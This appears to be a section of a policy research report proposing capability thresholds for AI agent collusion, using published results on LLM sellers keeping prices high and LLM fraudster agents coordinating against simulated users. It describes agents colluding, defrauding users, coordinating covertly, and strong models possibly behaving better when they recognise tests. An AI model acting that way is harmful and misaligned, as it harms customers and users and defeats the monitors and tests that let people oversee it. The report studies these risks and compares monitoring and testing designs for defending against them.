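The threshold's level should follow from the harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts AI with industries that limit risk directly. American aviation rules, for instance, allow failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. AI developers mostly use capability as a substitute for risk, which makes it hard to justify a particular level or safeguard. A profit gain of 0.5, for example, sounds arbitrary until it is translated into prices. In the standard two-firm game, it corresponds to both firms charging about 10 per cent more than the competitive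 price, and an authority can debate whether that is too much.

Ziosi and colleagues also warn that tests may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than it will have later. They identify problems without proposing solutions, so they don't suggest a size for the safety margin. One rough way to set it is to look at how far elicitation has fallen short before. With the small DeepSeek model, a tester who only instructed it to collude would have measured a profit gain 0.17 lower than steering produced. That gap comes from one model, but it suggests a margin of 0.2 is more sensible than one of 0.02.

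A short fraud test can understate the risk more than a weak prompt does. When Ren and colleagues limited DeepSeek-R1's private conversations to 5 rounds, 10.8 per cent ended in fraud, compared with 60.2 per cent when they allowed 40.

### Two illustrative thresholds

The thresholds below are illustrations. No developer or authority uses them, and every number in them is open to argument.

| Element | Pricing | Fraud |
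|---|---|---|
| Harm | Customers pay more than under competition | Users lose money to a group of agents |
| Agents tested | Two copies of the model, then the model with each of a fixed panel of partners | Ten copies of the model among 100 users played by a fixed model |
| Baseline | Competitive profit in the standard two-firm game | The same ten agents working alone |
| Level of concern | Profit gain of 0.5 | 10 more victims per 100 users |
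| Alert level, after the margin | Profit gain of 0.3 | 5 more victims per 100 users |
| Response | No control over prices until the planned deployment passes its own test | No release until safeguards bring the extra victims below 5 |

The responses follow a two-step structure that the Frontier Model Forum finds in most frameworks. Crossing a capability threshold triggers a closer assessment, and a separate standard then determines whether the model is safe enough to deploy with its safeguards in place.

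### Pricing: a threshold that small models have already crossed

The profit gains for the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and GPT-5-mini are calculated from published results of the two-firm game, as if both sellers always charged the average price.

| Sellers | Profit gain | Alert at 0.3? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 7 billion parameters, told to maximise profit | 0.44 | Yes |
| The same model, steered towards collusion | 0.78 | Yes |
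| DeepSeek, 32 billion parameters | about 0.91 | Yes |
| GPT-5.2, profit wording | 0.43 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4, told to maximise profit | 0.20 | No |
| GPT-5-mini, both sellers patient | about 0.14 | No |
| GPT-5-mini, one seller impatient | about 0.96 | Yes |
| Q-learning programs after long training | 0.70 to 0.90 | Yes |

The smallest model sets off the alert without any elicitation, and anyone can download it. The 32-billion-parameter model settled on a high price in all ten of its runs, which is unlikely to be chance. GPT-5-mini's patient sellers pass only because they charged too much. GPT-5.4's result comes from a run without any elicitation.

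A pricing program that doesn't model its rivals can still produce prices that look collusive. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven standard learning algorithms in a market where all customers buy from the cheaper seller. One of them, called UCB, tracks the profit from each price and gives a bonus to prices it has rarely tried. Two competing copies of UCB kept prices at 0.93 on a scale from cost (0) to the highest price allowed (1). Of the 21 pairings that didn't involve UCB, 20 ended at competitive prices. A threshold based on prices alone would flag UCB, although it cannot predict what rivals will do.

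A threshold that nearly everything crosses doesn't help a developer decide which model to hold back. Holding back a new model would also achieve little, since a firm that wanted high prices could use an old one. One type of threshold in the Frontier Model Forum's earlier brief depends on whether a model could "uniquely enable" a harmful scenario. No new model could uniquely enable high prices in a simple two-firm market.

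The test can still guide decisions about deployment. If an authority knows that almost any agent can collude in a two-seller market with visible prices, it has a reason to check every agent that sets prices in such a market. It can conclude this without retesting each new model, so the threshold works here as a finding about a type of market.

To distinguish between models, the drafter would need a harder game, perhaps with five sellers, unequal costs and secret discounts. Economists expect collusion to be difficult in such markets, so a model that colluded in one would be useful new evidence for an authority deciding whether to allow a merger. The harder game would also take longer to run. Keppo and colleagues' runs with three to five sellers took about 39 hours each on average, compared with about 8 for their two-seller runs on patience.

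### Fraud: one clear crossing

When the DeepSeek-R1 fraudsters coordinated, they had 41 victims per 100 users instead of 17. That increase of 24 is well above a level of concern of 10. But if users decide independently, the 95 per cent interval for the increase runs from about 12 to 36, so even with an effect this large, the lower end is only just above the level of concern.

Ren and colleagues made no such comparison for the other 15 models, but the totals are enough to rule some of them out, because coordination can't add more victims than the total. Eight models, including GPT-4o and the three Llama models in their main table, defrauded fewer than 5 users in 100 with the channel open, so they can't reach the alert level in this test. The other seven, including DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and two Claude models, would need a second run with the channel closed.

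Some of those seven would be hard to place. The rate for DeepSeek-V3 with 10 fraudsters and 100 users varies between 11 and 18 per cent across published tables. Ren and colleagues give 17 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, where the Shanghai report gave 11. These differences are larger than the margin between 5 and 10, so a developer would have to repeat the test many times.

Ren and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused only 0.3 per cent of the time, so refusals can't account for much of the gap between its score and DeepSeek-R1's. Activity and teamwork probably explain more of it. DeepSeek-R1's agents wrote 1,548 public comments, while GPT-4o's wrote 193. At least two DeepSeek-R1 fraudsters contacted the same user in 41 per cent of the cases the researchers counted, compared with 6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.

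The response can be tested separately. When another model watched public activity and banned suspicious accounts, the share of users that DeepSeek-V3 defrauded fell from 15 to 3 per cent. The monitor caught about three quarters of the fraudsters and banned no honest users. Warning labels reduced the share only to 10 per cent, and the fraudsters' success rate in private conversations rose slightly. A platform can run such a monitor regardless of who built the fraudsters' model, which matters because DeepSeek can't recall copies of R1 that people have downloaded.

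### Would every strong model cross it?

The main objection to a capability threshold is that the skills behind collusion also make agents useful. A pricing agent that can predict a rival's response can use the prediction to keep prices high or to win customers. Agents that divide up a coding job coordinate in much the same way as fraudsters who divide up their victims. As models get better at useful work, they will probably get better at collusion too, until every strong model crosses the threshold. The developer would then have to hold back its best models, weaken them or ignore the threshold, and it would probably ignore the threshold.

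The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges a similar problem in biology, where skills that speed up drug discovery could also help someone make a weapon. Developers still set thresholds for biology, but there they can test for help with particular steps that few honest users need. In pricing, the harmful act is an ordinary one, in which the agent sees its rival's price and leaves its own unchanged. Covert coordination is closer to the biological case, since a company seldom needs its agents to exchange messages it can't read. The objection is therefore weaker against a threshold for failed oversight than against one for prices.

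One reply is to measure the extra harm that collusion causes instead of the skills behind it, as the fraud threshold does. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was slightly more successful than DeepSeek-R1 in private conversations, but persuasion alone wouldn't trigger that threshold. This makes the threshold more specific, but training DeepSeek-R1 to cooperate less with other fraudsters might still make it worse at honest teamwork, which uses some of the same skills. The test would need a matching honest task, such as ten agents organising a charity appeal, to measure any such loss.

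Another reply is to restrict how models are deployed rather than the models themselves. Bichler and colleagues provide the best evidence for this approach. In one arrangement, each agent saw all past prices, including its rival's, and set a price every round. Pairs of these agents could keep prices high. In another, each agent received a summary every 25 rounds and assigned a probability to each possible price, and a program then drew prices from those probabilities. Pairs of these agents moved towards competitive prices. The second arrangement is also cheaper to run, and it earned more than standard learning algorithms by undercutting them while they were still learning, so some firms might adopt it voluntarily.

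But restricting one firm may not protect its customers. When Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that named a price every round with one that gave probabilities and couldn't see its rival's prices, the first set a high price and the second learned to charge a little less. Both prices could stay well above cost. An authority would have to consider which agents are deployed together in a market, which no single firm controls.

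The third reply is to accept that strong models will cross the threshold and to use the crossing only to trigger propensity tests. After a false alarm, the developer has to run extra tests but doesn't lose a product. This works only if some models stay below the threshold, since otherwise the developer could skip the capability test and run propensity tests on every model.

### Three designs compared

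The invented population of 1,000 pricing agents from the discussion of certification can show how much this matters. Of these agents, 100 collude and 900 compete. A capability test flags 95 of the colluding agents and 810 of the competing ones, while a propensity test flags 80 of the colluding agents and 36 of the competing ones. Suppose that the agents run on 20 models, and that all the colluding agents have the affordances they need to collude, such as a view of rivals' prices, while half of the competing agents lack at least one.

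A combined design first tests each model's capability, then checks the affordances of the agents that use the flagged models, and then runs a propensity test on the remaining agents. In the last row, a harder game replaces the easy two-firm game and flags 70 of the colluding agents and 200 of the others.

| Design | Colluders caught | Colluders missed | False alarms | Propensity tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
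| Capability alone | 95 | 5 | 810 | 0 |
| Propensity alone | 80 | 20 | 36 | 1,000 |
| Easy capability gate, then affordances and propensity | 76 | 24 | 16 | 500 |
| Hard capability gate, then affordances and propensity | 56 | 44 | 4 | 170 |

A threshold based on capability alone requires the least testing, because a tester examines 20 models instead of 1,000 agents, but about nine in ten of its alarms are false. A threshold based on propensity alone produces far fewer false alarms, but testers must examine every agent and retest it whenever a firm changes its instructions. In Garra's replication, changing only the wording of the instructions cut the share of runs that ended above the competitive price from 76 to 29 per cent.

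The easy gate adds very little. Without it, the affordance check would leave 550 agents to test, and the propensity test would catch 80 colluders with 18 false alarms. The gate saves 50 tests but misses four more colluders. The hard gate saves many more tests, but it misses agents that can collude in easy markets but not in difficult ones, as the small DeepSeek model might. An authority could reduce this problem by matching the gate to the market, using the two-firm game for a town with two petrol stations and the harder game for a market with five supermarkets.

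Money may not be the main obstacle to testing. Garra's experiments cost about $100 in total, and even if testing each agent cost that much, 1,000 propensity tests would cost $100,000. Realistic tests are slower and more expensive, as Ziosi and colleagues note, and a simulated market has to resemble the one in which the agent will work.

The table also assumes that a propensity test works equally well on weak and strong models. If strong models recognise tests and behave better in them, the test is less reliable on the models that pass the gate, which are the ones the combined design uses it for. If the test catches only half of the colluders that pass the hard gate, the design finds 35 of the 100.

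How much this matters depends on the harm. A developer choosing a checking model may accept many false alarms, because each one leads only to a second checker or some extra human review, while a missed case could let sabotage through. A threshold based on capability alone may then be enough. For fraud, a criminal supplies the goal, so a test of what the model does unprompted is largely irrelevant, and the refusal rates suggest that few of the tested models would have refused. In pricing, false alarms harm honest firms and their customers, so the affordance and propensity checks are worth doing.
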